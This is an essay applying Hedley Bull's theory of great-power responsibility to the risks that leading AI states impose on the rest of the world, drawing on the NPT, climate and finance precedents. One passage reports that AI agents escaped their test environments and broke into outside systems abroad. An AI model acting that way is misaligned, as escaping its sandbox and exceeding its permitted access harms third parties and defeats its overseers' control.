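# Great-Power Special Responsibilities and the Imposition of AI Risk

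## What great-power responsibility means and why AI raises the question

Great-power responsibility is the idea that the strongest states owe the world something that ordinary states do not, chiefly the upkeep of order among states, and that they hold certain privileges in return. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull gave the idea its best-known form in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Advanced AI gives it a new use. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and a bad accident or a bad misuse could hurt people in countries that had no part in building them. Someone who wanted to defend this arrangement could borrow from Bull and argue as follows:

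1. Great powers bear special duties to maintain international order.
2. Bearing these duties earns them privileges that other states lack.
3. The leading AI states are great powers of this kind.
4. So the leading AI states may expose everyone else to risks from AI that other states may not impose.

Each later section tests one of these steps. The argument's conclusion is strong. It implies that if Norway and the United States each trained an equally dangerous system, Norway would wrong the rest of the world and the United States would not. The first three steps do not establish this conclusion by themselves. A state might earn some privileges, such as a permanent seat on a council, without earning the privilege of risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the privileges include.

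### The society of states

Bull belonged to the English School, a tradition in international relations which holds that states form a kind of society even though no government stands above them. The teaching notes *Class on Hedley Bull* begin with his distinction between an international system and an international society. States form a *system* when they interact so much that each has to consider what the others will do. They form a *society* when they also recognise some common interests, treat common rules as binding and cooperate in running common institutions. Bull counted settled practices as well as organisations as institutions, and he included diplomacy, the balance of power, war and the great powers themselves. The Mongol conquests are an example of contact without society. The Mongols justified them by the Mandate of Heaven, but the peoples in their path did not share that belief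 and so had no reason to submit to it.

The great powers are supposed to look after order, a word Bull also used narrowly. Order among states is a pattern of activity that sustains a few basic goals: limits on violence, the keeping of agreements, secure possession of property, and beyond these the survival of the state system, the independence of its members, and peace. Bull did not include justice, which he thought was a separate good. As Loke notes in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, however, Bull later wrote that order and justice are each best achieved alongside the other.

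English School writers still disagree about how much the great powers have to manage. Pluralists limit the job to maintaining the conditions that let states coexist. Solidarists want international society to pursue justice as well, and often put individual people ahead of states. The difference is large for AI. A pluralist might be fairly content if AI never led to war between the United States and China. A solidarist would also ask what the two countries owed the victims of an AI-assisted attack in Lagos.

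Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, doubt that the social side of great-power responsibility matters much. Most of them accept that states appeal to shared norms, but they argue that strong states can win acceptance for whichever norms suit them, which the British historian E. H. Carr called "power over opinion". Bull replied that even an insincere appeal to a shared norm constrains a state a little, because the state has to find a justification that others can accept, and they are unlikely to accept one that gives no weight to their interests. The teaching notes treat this as a deep point but add that Bull gives no examples and that the constraint may not be very tight. If he is even partly right, a leading AI state that calls itself responsible, sincerely or not, gives its critics a standard to use against it.

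### What makes a state a great power

Great-power responsibility is an attempt to reconcile the legal equality of states with their very unequal power. Loke describes the relationship as largely transactional. Great powers receive privileges in return for taking on a managing role, and other states may contest those privileges when they perform it badly. On this view, hierarchy can coexist with sovereign equality because the lesser states have, in some sense, agreed to it.

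Whether a state counts as a great power depends on the definition used. In Loke's summary, the realist John Mearsheimer defines a great power as a state that can put up a conventional military fight against the strongest state in the world, though it need not be able to win. Realism has room for the idea of great-power responsibility, since Kenneth Waltz, another realist, wrote that the most capable states "take on special responsibilities". But Waltz thought these states manage the system out of self-interest, because it favours them, and he did not endorse the notion of an international society.

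Bull kept the requirement of capability and added a social one. Both outsiders and the state's own leaders and people must see a great power as having "certain special rights and duties". He also set conditions that great powers must meet for others to accept their management as legitimate. He described roles that great powers can play and sometimes do, so step 1 is best read as a standard that a great power may fail to meet.

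The choice between these definitions determines how hard step 3 is to prove. Under the realist definition, counting warships or computer chips more or less settles the matter, but very little follows morally, since being strong does not give a state a right to endanger others. Under Bull's definition, someone would have to show that other states recognise the United States and China as holding special rights and duties, and that this recognition extends to AI. That requirement could give step 3 some moral weight, but it also makes the step much harder to establish.

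The word "legitimate" is similarly ambiguous. In the descriptive sense, a role is legitimate when others accept it as rightful, which a good enough survey of governments could establish. In the normative sense, a role is legitimate when it is rightful, whatever anyone thinks of it. English School writers rely heavily on acceptance, and it's easy to move from saying that a role is accepted to saying that it is rightful without noticing.

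Suppose a hundred governments signed a declaration welcoming American leadership on AI safety, many of them because they needed American chips. That leadership would be legitimate in the descriptive sense. Whether it was rightful would depend on other things, like how free the signatories were to refuse and whether they spoke for the people at risk. A state could also do everything a fair arrangement required of it and meet only resentment. Acceptance alone can't settle the normative question, though it is relevant because consent often changes what people may do to one another. Step 4 is normative because it is about what the leading AI states *may* do.

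### Frontier AI and the risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including unreleased ones. In late 2026 these models work as agents that, given a goal, plan, write and run code, and operate other computer systems with little supervision. They also speed up AI research, which raises the worry that AI could help build its successors faster than people can keep control of them. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of several leading companies, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, have called for a slower pace. The effects already reach across borders. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and got into outside systems, including a German software wiki and two Australian public-sector sites. The company has since notified more than 100 organisations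 of misaligned activity by its agents.

Three kinds of risk matter most for people abroad. The most familiar is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to hack, spread disinformation or prepare an attack, and the victims can be anywhere. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of terrorist attempts and the share that succeed, though the physical difficulty of carrying out an attack still limits the damage. The second risk is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang consider their analysis of this risk the most speculative part of their work, but they identify one plausible route, in which states at war rush systems into use before making them safe. The third is war between states. AI can shorten the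 time leaders have to decide, fake material can disrupt communication in a crisis, and autonomous weapons can make it harder for a great power to restrain the smaller allies it arms. A local war could then pull in the great powers behind each side.

The only evidence on how likely these harms are is expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, held over three rounds so that they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and weapons design, was 21.5 per cent. When the experts assumed that pragmatic safeguards were in place,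 their estimates were still above 10 per cent for five of the 24 types.

The survey counted an event as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The figures are also averages of opinion, not estimates based on a record of past catastrophes. Still, an argument about risk imposition requires only a more than trivial chance of harm, and the survey does support that.

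The same panel rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem, because those best placed to reduce the risks are not the ones who will suffer most from them. Their study groups people by role, not nationality. But because developers cluster in one or two countries, the same mismatch also exists between countries.

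### The leading AI states and everyone else

Computing capacity, or compute, is the easiest part of AI power to measure. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, while Britain, Germany and Japan had become marginal. Customers can rent many of these machines remotely, so a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, June 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major concentrations of AI chips in operation.

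More recent estimates put the American lead over China above the five to one implied by those 2025 shares. Parrack estimates about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), estimates roughly seven to one. The gap may have widened, or the estimates may count different things.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compared a Chinese data centre with an American one. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it was likely to hold. From this they estimated that its computing capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of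 the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world.

The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will grow by roughly three quarters by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind. Some of China's lag results from US export controls, to which Cottier and Bye attribute the weakness of Huawei's chips.

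The two countries are much closer when judged by their models. Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and Parrack also describes a lead of a few months. Research speed does not rise in proportion to the number of chips, because research is hard to split into parallel pieces. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Both countries can therefore fairly be called leading AI states, with China clearly second.

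The leading AI states are not obviously the same countries as the great powers. Britain holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council but has a very small share of the world's AI supercomputers. India has more people than China but plays little part in AI. A defender of step 3 has to say which kind of rank brings the privileges.

The bystanders, people living outside both China and the United States, number 6,538.7 million, or 78.8 per cent of the world's population. Worldometer gives 2026 populations of 1,412.9 million for China and 349.0 million for the United States, a total of 1,761.9 million. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces a United Nations projection of 8,300.7 million people worldwide on 1 July 2026.

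If a risk from frontier AI is global, nearly four fifths of the people exposed to it live outside the United States and China, where most of the companies creating the risk are based. Many Americans and Chinese may have had no real say either, but their own governments could at least order the companies to stop. The imbalance is even greater among states, since 191 of the UN's 193 members are neither the United States nor China. On Bull's account, recognition by those 191 states would turn a claimed special responsibility into an actual one.

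## The conditions Hedley Bull set for legitimate great-power management

Bull thought the great powers needed more than strength for other states to accept their special position. *The Great Powers and International Order*, the ninth chapter of *The Anarchical Society* (Bull, 1977), covers what the great powers are, what role they play in international order, and what role they were playing at the time. His conditions for keeping other states' consent provide a fairly concrete test for any state that claims special privileges over AI.

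### Six roles

Great powers contribute to order, in Bull's view, by managing their relations with one another and by using their superior strength to give some direction to everyone else's affairs. Loke borrows terms for these from Ian Clark, a later English School writer: a "horizontal concert" among the great powers and a "vertical hierarchy" between them and the rest. Bull divided the work into six roles, of which the first three belong to the concert and the others to the hierarchy:

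1. Preserving the general balance of power, so that no single state can dominate the rest.
2. Avoiding crises with one another, and controlling the ones that break out anyway.
3. Limiting war, which includes keeping smaller states' wars from drawing them in.
4. Using local preponderance, where one great power acts alone to keep order in its own neighbourhood.
5. Agreeing on spheres of influence, regions in which each great power lets another have the main say.
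6. Acting together as a concert or a condominium. A concert is a habit of consultation and joint action, while a condominium comes closer to joint government.

Some great-power management is uglier than the term suggests. Bull cited a study of the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim that Moscow could intervene in a socialist country if socialism there was in danger. Sending Soviet tanks into Prague could count as a great power keeping local order, even if the Czechs objected.

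Bull added that his list "is not a description of what great powers actually do", so a leading AI state can't cite the six roles as evidence that it performs any of them. Loke also quotes Bull's earlier remark that great powers take up responsibility only intermittently. According to Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and his contribution to international relations*, realists treat irrational foreign policy as an aberration, whereas Bull thought folly and miscalculation were always possible.

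The roles fit AI unevenly. Preserving a balance, for example, requires knowing where it stands. Friedmann (2014), in *Towards a Genealogy of Great Powers and Responsibility*, notes that governments could not properly compare one another's people and resources until statistics and efficient diplomatic networks appeared in the late eighteenth century. Before that, they judged power mostly by who won wars. AI has a milder version of this problem, because the American lead over China looks enormous when measured by chips but rather small when measured by models.

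Bull's roles are also mostly about war, and a loss-of-control accident isn't a war. But Buzan (2016), in *Great power management in international society*, argues that the functions of great-power management have changed since the eighteenth century and have spread from traditional to non-traditional security. Non-traditional security usually includes dangers like pandemics and climate change, and if great-power management covers those, it probably covers dangerous AI too.

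### Whether "management" names anything

Alexander Astrov, in an essay for E-International Relations, doubts that great-power management is a distinct institution. Nobody disputes that war, diplomacy and the other institutions on Bull's list exist, but what "management" refers to is much less clear. If great powers manage their relations with one another by keeping a balance of power, then management is just another name for that balance. If they manage smaller states by exploiting their strength, then international society looks the same as the realists' world, in which capabilities decide everything.

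Astrov attributes the problem to Bull's wish to avoid comparing the society of states to a single state. Inside a state, people who direct others usually hold an office that authorizes them to do so. Bull wanted the great powers to hold their position by right, but he didn't want to say that they rule, so it is unclear what that right consists of.

The history of the Concert of Europe helps with the first half of the objection. The Concert grew out of the Congress of Vienna, where Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, the main victors over Napoleon, led the peace negotiations. Mueller's *The Concert of Europe* credits it with preventing war between great powers from 1815 to 1854 and again from 1871 to 1914. That may be too generous, since RAND notes that scholars still disagree about nearly every fundamental aspect of the Concert. But its basic rule is reasonably clear. In Friedmann's account,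 which draws on Clark and others, the powers tied the balance of power to the territorial settlement and agreed to change that settlement only by common consent.

A state can break a rule like this without disturbing the balance of power. When Austria annexed the small Free City of Kraków in 1846, the balance hardly changed, but Britain and France protested because the Vienna settlement had guaranteed the city's independence. So great-power management can involve more than maintaining the balance of power.

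The charge that great-power management is simply dominance is harder to answer, but Bull gave a partial answer by distinguishing three kinds of local preponderance. A state exercises *dominance* when it habitually uses force against its neighbours and ignores their sovereignty, as the United States did in the Caribbean in the early twentieth century. It has *primacy* when the others follow it freely, as in NATO. *Hegemony*, which Bull defined more narrowly than most writers do, is the middle case, in which the strong state uses force only occasionally and reluctantly. A similar distinction matters in AI, where other countries might adopt a leading state's safety standards because they found them useful or because it had threatened to cut off their chips.

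Clark's books came before Astrov's essay, but they suggest a reply to it. As Friedmann reports, Clark treats great-power management as a form of collective hegemony, and he defines hegemony as a practice of special rights and responsibilities that international society, or a constituency within it, confers on states with the resources to lead. Dominance requires only the resources. But as Astrov and Friedmann both notice, the consent that matters most in Clark's account is the consent of the great powers to one another. On that basis, Washington and Beijing could make their joint management of AI legitimate without asking anyone else. Clark's answer therefore separates management from dominance for the great powers, but much less so for the bystanders.

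Astrov describes another solution, which draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In early modern Europe, "police" meant all the ways a state built up its strength while keeping order at home. Since a badly run state could upset the balance for everybody, its neighbours had an interest in how it was governed. Management would then mean supervising how other states run their affairs, which is different from balancing against them. A great power that insisted on inspecting the security of foreign data centres would be managing in this sense, but it would also have to justify exempting its own from inspection.

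### Castlereagh's letter

Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, used the word "management" before Bull did, in a letter about how the great powers should handle the other states at Vienna. He advised treating those states as a body, with "early and becoming respect", while the great powers kept the real power in their own hands "without openly assuming authority to their exclusion". This would give the great powers "a sort of sanction" for what they were "determined at all events to do", and they could then keep meeting by themselves for as long as they liked.

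The letter is unusually candid that the great powers would ask the smaller states for their approval, but that a refusal would change nothing. The same method could be used in AI. Two governments could settle the text of a safety agreement and invite a hundred others to endorse it the next day. Most would sign, partly because the text is decent and partly because staying out would be worse, but none would have had a real chance to alter it.

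### What keeps other states' consent

Commentators usually draw four conditions from Bull: great powers should not formalise the full extent of their special position, should avoid conspicuously disorderly acts, should meet some of the demands for just change, and should bring secondary powers into the arrangement. These are all conditions for *keeping consent*, so they test legitimacy only in the descriptive sense.

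Bull's advice against formalising the position is close to Castlereagh's. If a document spells out the inequality between states, every weaker government has to accept or reject its lower rank in public. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts that when the founders of the UN wrote the veto into its rules, the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led a group of states that tried to limit it. They failed, but the tension between equality and privilege never went away. Bull's wording does leave room for some written privileges, since he advises great powers to keep quiet only about the *full* extent of their position.

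In AI, a state would break this condition by declaring that it alone may train a certain class of model, or by signing a treaty that named two countries as licensed to train such models and prohibited all others. It would meet the condition by accepting a limit on dangerous models that applied equally to every country, even if only two countries were close to reaching it.

This is the least attractive of the four conditions, because a state can satisfy it by being discreet. Secrecy about a privilege avoids provoking people, but it doesn't make the privilege fairer, and it makes the great power harder to hold to its side of the bargain. If a leading AI state owes other states prompt warning of accidents, they would presumably want that duty written down. The sensible reading is that a great power should state its duties explicitly while being modest about its rights, though this goes a bit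 beyond what Bull said.

Avoiding disorderly acts matters because great powers claim privileges for keeping order, and one that spreads disorder undermines its own claim. Using an AI system to shut down another country's hospitals in peacetime would plainly break this condition. A state would meet it by keeping such systems under control, and by helping the victims quickly if it lost control of one.

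Accidents are the difficult case. Suppose a company's AI agents break into computers abroad without its government's orders or knowledge. A single incident probably wouldn't count as a disorderly act by the state if the government promptly disclosed it and made good the damage. If it happened five times and the government changed nothing, other states could reasonably treat the sixth as the government's own act. A government that knew of the danger beforehand and could have stopped it would have a weak excuse even the first time.

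The word "conspicuously" raises a deeper problem. If a laboratory runs an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and no disaster follows, people abroad may never find out. The state's reputation stays intact, even though it exposed people to the same risk as if the experiment had gone wrong. Risk imposition is usually invisible until harm occurs, so this condition will miss most of the risks, though it will cover many of the harms. A test for AI would have to either drop the word or require states to disclose enough for outsiders to see the risks those states impose.

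For Bull, great powers that want others to accept their management have to give something up as well as behave well, because states that see no prospect of improvement have little reason to support the existing order. This fits what he was taught as a student. In *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher 2008), his widow, Mary Bull, recalls that John Anderson, his philosophy professor in Sydney, taught him to see any society as a collection of competing interests and government's main task as finding compromises between them.

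Great powers only have to meet *some* of the demands, and Bull's writing on South Africa partly suggests which ones. Hoffmann quotes him arguing that the world had no consensus against communist or military oppression to match its consensus against white supremacism, and that only opposition to white supremacism could unite the international community. A great power that ignored a demand with such broad support would face greater consequences than one that ignored a demand from a few neighbours.

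Bystander states might demand access to advanced models, a share of the profits, warning of dangers or compensation for harm. These demands can conflict. Giving every government a powerful model would meet the demand for access but might also help terrorists, and Hoffmann notes that Bull himself thought order and justice could not always be reconciled. Refusing that one demand therefore need not break the condition, but refusing all of them would. Giving free chatbots to a country that had complained about being endangered would arguably break it too, because the gift doesn't respond to the demand. A fund that paid foreign victims of AI accidents would come much closer to doing so.

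Secondary powers matter because they are strong enough to obstruct an arrangement that leaves them out. In AI, some of them have leverage that isn't military. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with those chips. A leading AI state would meet the condition by giving such countries incident reports and enough say in safety rules to be able to change the result. It would violate the condition if it presented them with finished rules, as the great powers did with their decisions at Vienna.

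This condition is probably the easiest for great powers to satisfy out of self-interest alone, but it does little for weaker states. Winning over Japan and the Netherlands would make an AI arrangement more durable, but it would not much help Bolivia, which is exposed to the same risks and has no chip industry to bargain with. The condition may also conflict with the advice against formalising privileges, since secondary powers tend to want their role guaranteed in writing.

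### The superpowers in 1980

Bull later judged the United States and the Soviet Union in a 1980 essay, "The Great Irresponsibles?", whose title reverses a phrase of Alfred Zimmern's. Loke recounts that Zimmern hoped in 1939 that moral responsibility would transform power so much that Great Powers would give way to "Great Responsibles". Bull concluded that neither superpower was living up to this hope.

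Events at the time help explain the essay's verdict. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979, a highly conspicuous act of disorder. President Carter then asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Whether or not his response was justified, both governments were now neglecting what Bull considered the first part of a great power's job, managing relations with the other great powers. Neither was doing much for poorer countries that wanted a fairer economic order.

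The essay also makes a more general complaint, which would apply even to well-behaved great powers. Friedmann quotes Bull's remark that the order they maintain is "their preferred order". A rule can be good for everyone and still suit its author best. A ban on training very large models outside a few inspected sites, for instance, might reduce the danger while also keeping every competitor permanently behind. Bystanders would have to work out how much of the rule was for their protection. The proposing state's self-interest gives them a reason to want independent evidence about the danger. It doesn't by itself discredit the rule, because English School writers expect great powers to act from an enlightened self-interest that takes other states into account.

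Neither superpower lost its missiles or its permanent seat on the Security Council by failing the test, but each lost some of its claim to other states' acceptance. If that's right, the argument for AI privileges needs an amendment to its second step, which is that bearing special duties earns a state special privileges. The amended step would add that a state keeps the privileges only as long as it performs the duties. This works tolerably well for privileges that others can withdraw, such as leading a negotiation. It works badly for a privilege of imposing risk, because a state might lose its standing only after a company on its territory had published a dangerous model, when nobody could recall the copies.

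## Why other states must confer the role

Bull made recognition by others part of what a great power is, but he left it rather unclear what recognition adds to strength. In *Nuclear proliferation*, a chapter of their book *Special Responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) argue that powerful states cannot create special responsibilities just by asserting them, because the states they address have to recognise the claim. Capability becomes accepted authority only with that recognition, which other states can give on one issue and withhold on another. In 2010 the United States had the same army and economy whether the issue was nuclear weapons, carbon emissions or banking, but other states accepted its leadership to very different degrees on each.

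*Special Responsibilities* began as a book about hegemony. Its co-authors recall in the preface that they changed the subject after noticing that people routinely expected hegemons to take special responsibility for solving global problems. In *Conclusion*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) argue that "responsibility" is more than a polite word for American authority, and use a speech by Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, as their example. Gates told NATO allies that the United States should not withdraw from its global responsibilities, and asked them to carry more of the load. He needed their cooperation, so he had to appeal to standards they shared.

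### Why a state can't appoint itself

Former US secretary of state Madeleine Albright called the United States the "indispensable nation" and said it saw further than other countries. Walt (2013), reviewing *Special Responsibilities*, notes that governments sometimes make such claims to win support at home for a costly policy or to excuse themselves from rules that weaker states are expected to follow.

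If Albright was right about American foresight, Norway would have a reason to listen to American warnings about AI, but not yet a reason to tolerate dangers that Americans create. A state can give itself new duties, as anyone can by making a promise, but it can't cancel other people's claims against it just by announcing that it has. If a man declares himself responsible for the safety of his street, his neighbours may hold him to it, but his declaration doesn't entitle him to keep dynamite in his garage.

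Another objection to self-appointment is that rival states could both claim the role. If an American declaration obliged China to defer, a Chinese declaration would oblige the United States to defer, and the two states could demand opposite things.

In an emergency, people can act without being appointed. A doctor who sees someone collapse should help, and the crowd should let her through. Similarly, if an AI system were attacking hospitals across Africa and only American engineers could stop it, African governments would have good reason to cooperate with them at once. But that reason comes from the patients' need and the engineers' skill, so it would apply equally to Chinese engineers who could do the job. It also covers only the rescue, just as helping the patient doesn't entitle the doctor to test risky drugs on the crowd.

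### Loke's four questions

Loke breaks great-power responsibility into four questions: who is responsible, to whom, for what, and why. A state's own answer to each may differ from the answer others give. A state may claim a role that others refuse to accept, or others may press it to take a role its own politicians don't want.

China in the 1940s is one of Loke's cases. Franklin Roosevelt wanted it to be one of "Four Policemen" keeping the peace after the war, and Chiang Kai-shek's government welcomed the idea. Winston Churchill thought it "quite untrue" that China was the equal of Britain, the United States or Russia. American sponsorship got China into important wartime conferences anyway. At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, where the powers planned the United Nations, the Chinese wanted more attention to racial equality, justice and international law, but they didn't push hard, partly because they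 feared compromising their new status. Loke concludes that recognition from several groups may matter, and that these groups can disagree. The episode also suggests that a state that owes its rank to one sponsor may find it awkward to use that rank.

States disagree about all four questions when it comes to AI.

Who would confer the role? In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while Spain's delegate said AI needed frameworks "that no State can build by itself". According to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), China wants an equal seat where countries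 set AI standards. Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing have held their own AI dialogue, described in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

*To whom is the responsibility owed?* The American delegate described AI as one of the technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, which suggests a responsibility mainly to Americans. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair say in how the world governs AI.

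In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was open to all 193 member states, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and the like. Most other groups put safety first.

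If bystander governments mainly want computers and training, a leading AI state could supply those and claim to have met the responsibility that others assigned to it, without making its models safer. The people at risk might have different priorities from their governments, as the other groups in Geneva did, though organisations that send submissions to the UN are not a random sample of the public.

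A special responsibility can be justified on different grounds. In 2009 Barack Obama, standing beside China's president Hu Jintao, welcomed a Chinese role in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". Bukovansky and colleagues, in their *Introduction* (2012), read this as an attempt to reassign responsibilities to match the new distribution of resources. Chiang had instead appealed to China's civilisation and its rightful place in Asia. For AI, one could also appeal to who causes the risk or who profits from it. The choice of grounds affects how long the role lasts, because a responsibility based on capacity should shrink if the state falls behind, while a responsibility for harm already caused should not.

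### A written bargain, a disputed one and a missing one

The clearest example of conferral in the three case studies of *Special Responsibilities* is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty divides its members into two legal classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members count as non-nuclear-weapon states, even if they later build a nuclear weapon.

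The two classes have different duties. The five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them. The rest give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons while they remain members, and accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In exchange, they keep access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race, though it sets no deadline. The main burden of Article VI falls on the states with arsenals to give up.

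The NPT is probably the best precedent for a defender of AI privileges. More than 180 states agreed to live alongside arsenals that could kill their people, although some critics call the division "nuclear apartheid". But those states accepted the inequality in writing and in return for concessions, including a promise to work towards ending it. They didn't grant the five nuclear-weapon states a right to keep the weapons forever. A leading AI state relying on this precedent would have to say what it was offering in return and when its special position would end.

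It is unclear how well the bargain has held up. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows that by the fourth draft, negotiators had cut or softened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. They had also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain if they neglected their own.

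The failed review conferences don't show that the other members have withdrawn their acceptance. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five's resistance to serious disarmament talks, but the disputes that blocked agreement were narrower. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the latest failure to a quarrel between the United States and Iran, and the 2022 failure to Russian objections over a Ukrainian power plant that Russia occupied. The treaty still has 191 parties, but they may be staying because leaving would make most of them less safe without removing any American or Russian warheads, so their membership doesn't show that they still think the bargain is fair.

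In climate policy, states have argued over how to divide responsibilities. Rich countries such as the United States caused most of the problem, but nobody can solve it unless China and India also make costly emissions cuts. States agreed on the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", but the agreement has been fragile because they disagree about who has to do what. Domestic politics, in the United States and elsewhere, made things worse. This is Loke's second kind of gap, in which others assign a responsibility that the state's own politicians resist. Conferral can therefore fail because other states withhold the role or because domestic politicians, such as those in Congress, reject it.

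In finance, responsibility was clearer at first. Under the 1944 Bretton Woods system, other countries tied their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price. Its special responsibility later weakened, partly because the US share of the world economy fell and partly because governments came to rely on markets, private firms and informal networks. Eventually, it was no longer clear that any single actor was responsible for managing the system.

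AI currently looks more like finance than like the NPT, because private firms build the models and governments have made only loose arrangements with one another. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which American developers can give their government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. This is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Other states can't easily confer responsibility for frontier AI on a government that declines to control who builds it.

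### Stephen Walt's objections

Walt, a prominent realist, admired much of the book but thought its cases supported realism more than its co-authors admitted. The United States and Russia may have cut their nuclear arsenals because they felt a special responsibility under the NPT. But they may also have wanted to save money and improve relations, and both were still modernising the weapons they kept. Slow progress on climate looks like another example of states putting short-term self-interest first. In all three of the book's cases, material capability still mattered most in determining whether a state could even consider a special role.

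Walt also objected that few if any great powers follow the ethical principle the book defends, that capable states should help those most vulnerable to global risks. He added that the book offers no theory of its own, in the sense of "if–then" statements that evidence could count against, so readers can't use it to predict when special responsibilities will produce better management. In Walt's view, powerful states are most likely to cooperate when they see that supplying a collective good serves their own narrow interest.

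The ethical complaint is the easiest to answer, because people's frequent failure to do their duty doesn't show that they had no duty. Bukovansky and colleagues also discuss the ethics in a separate chapter, after the empirical cases, so someone could reject their principle and still accept that special responsibilities depend on recognition.

The best reply on self-interest is that Walt and Bukovansky and colleagues are partly explaining different things. Walt is explaining why a state cuts its arsenal, while Bukovansky and colleagues are explaining why some actions count as legitimate and others don't. They chose nuclear weapons partly because a purely material account should work most easily there, with power and role matching so closely that a social idea of responsibility adds nothing. But the match isn't complete, since India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and the NPT doesn't recognise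 either as a nuclear-weapon state. For decades India also had great difficulty buying civilian nuclear technology abroad, while Britain and France did not. Capability alone doesn't explain that difference very well. A realist could answer that the five recognised states wrote the rules to suit themselves. That is true, but they still needed other states to sign.

The complaint about testable conditions is mostly right. The book's thesis could be turned into a test. If acceptance matters, a state that is equally strong on two issues should get more cooperation on the one where other states accept its role, even when their interests in both are similar. The three cases can't settle this because the interests at stake in nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and banking are so different. The conferral thesis is therefore better supported as an account of what makes a role legitimate in the descriptive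 sense than as a prediction of how states will behave.

That is less damaging here than it would be elsewhere, because step 4 is a normative claim. Even if Walt is entirely right, and the United States manages AI risk only when this suits it, self-interest gives no state a right to endanger others. A defender of AI privileges who lacks evidence that other states have conferred the role therefore can't rely on realism instead.

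### What would count as conferral for AI

A treaty would be the strongest evidence that other states had conferred the role. Governments would have to read and argue over its text, and many would need their parliaments to approve it. The treaty could also specify which risks they were accepting, what they would get in return and how they could leave. No treaty of this kind covers frontier AI.

Other states have come closest to conferring the role by joining two rival groupings. According to Tanner and colleagues, by the summer of 2026 Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But a country can want secure chip supplies, or a place in a Chinese-led organisation, without having any view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model.

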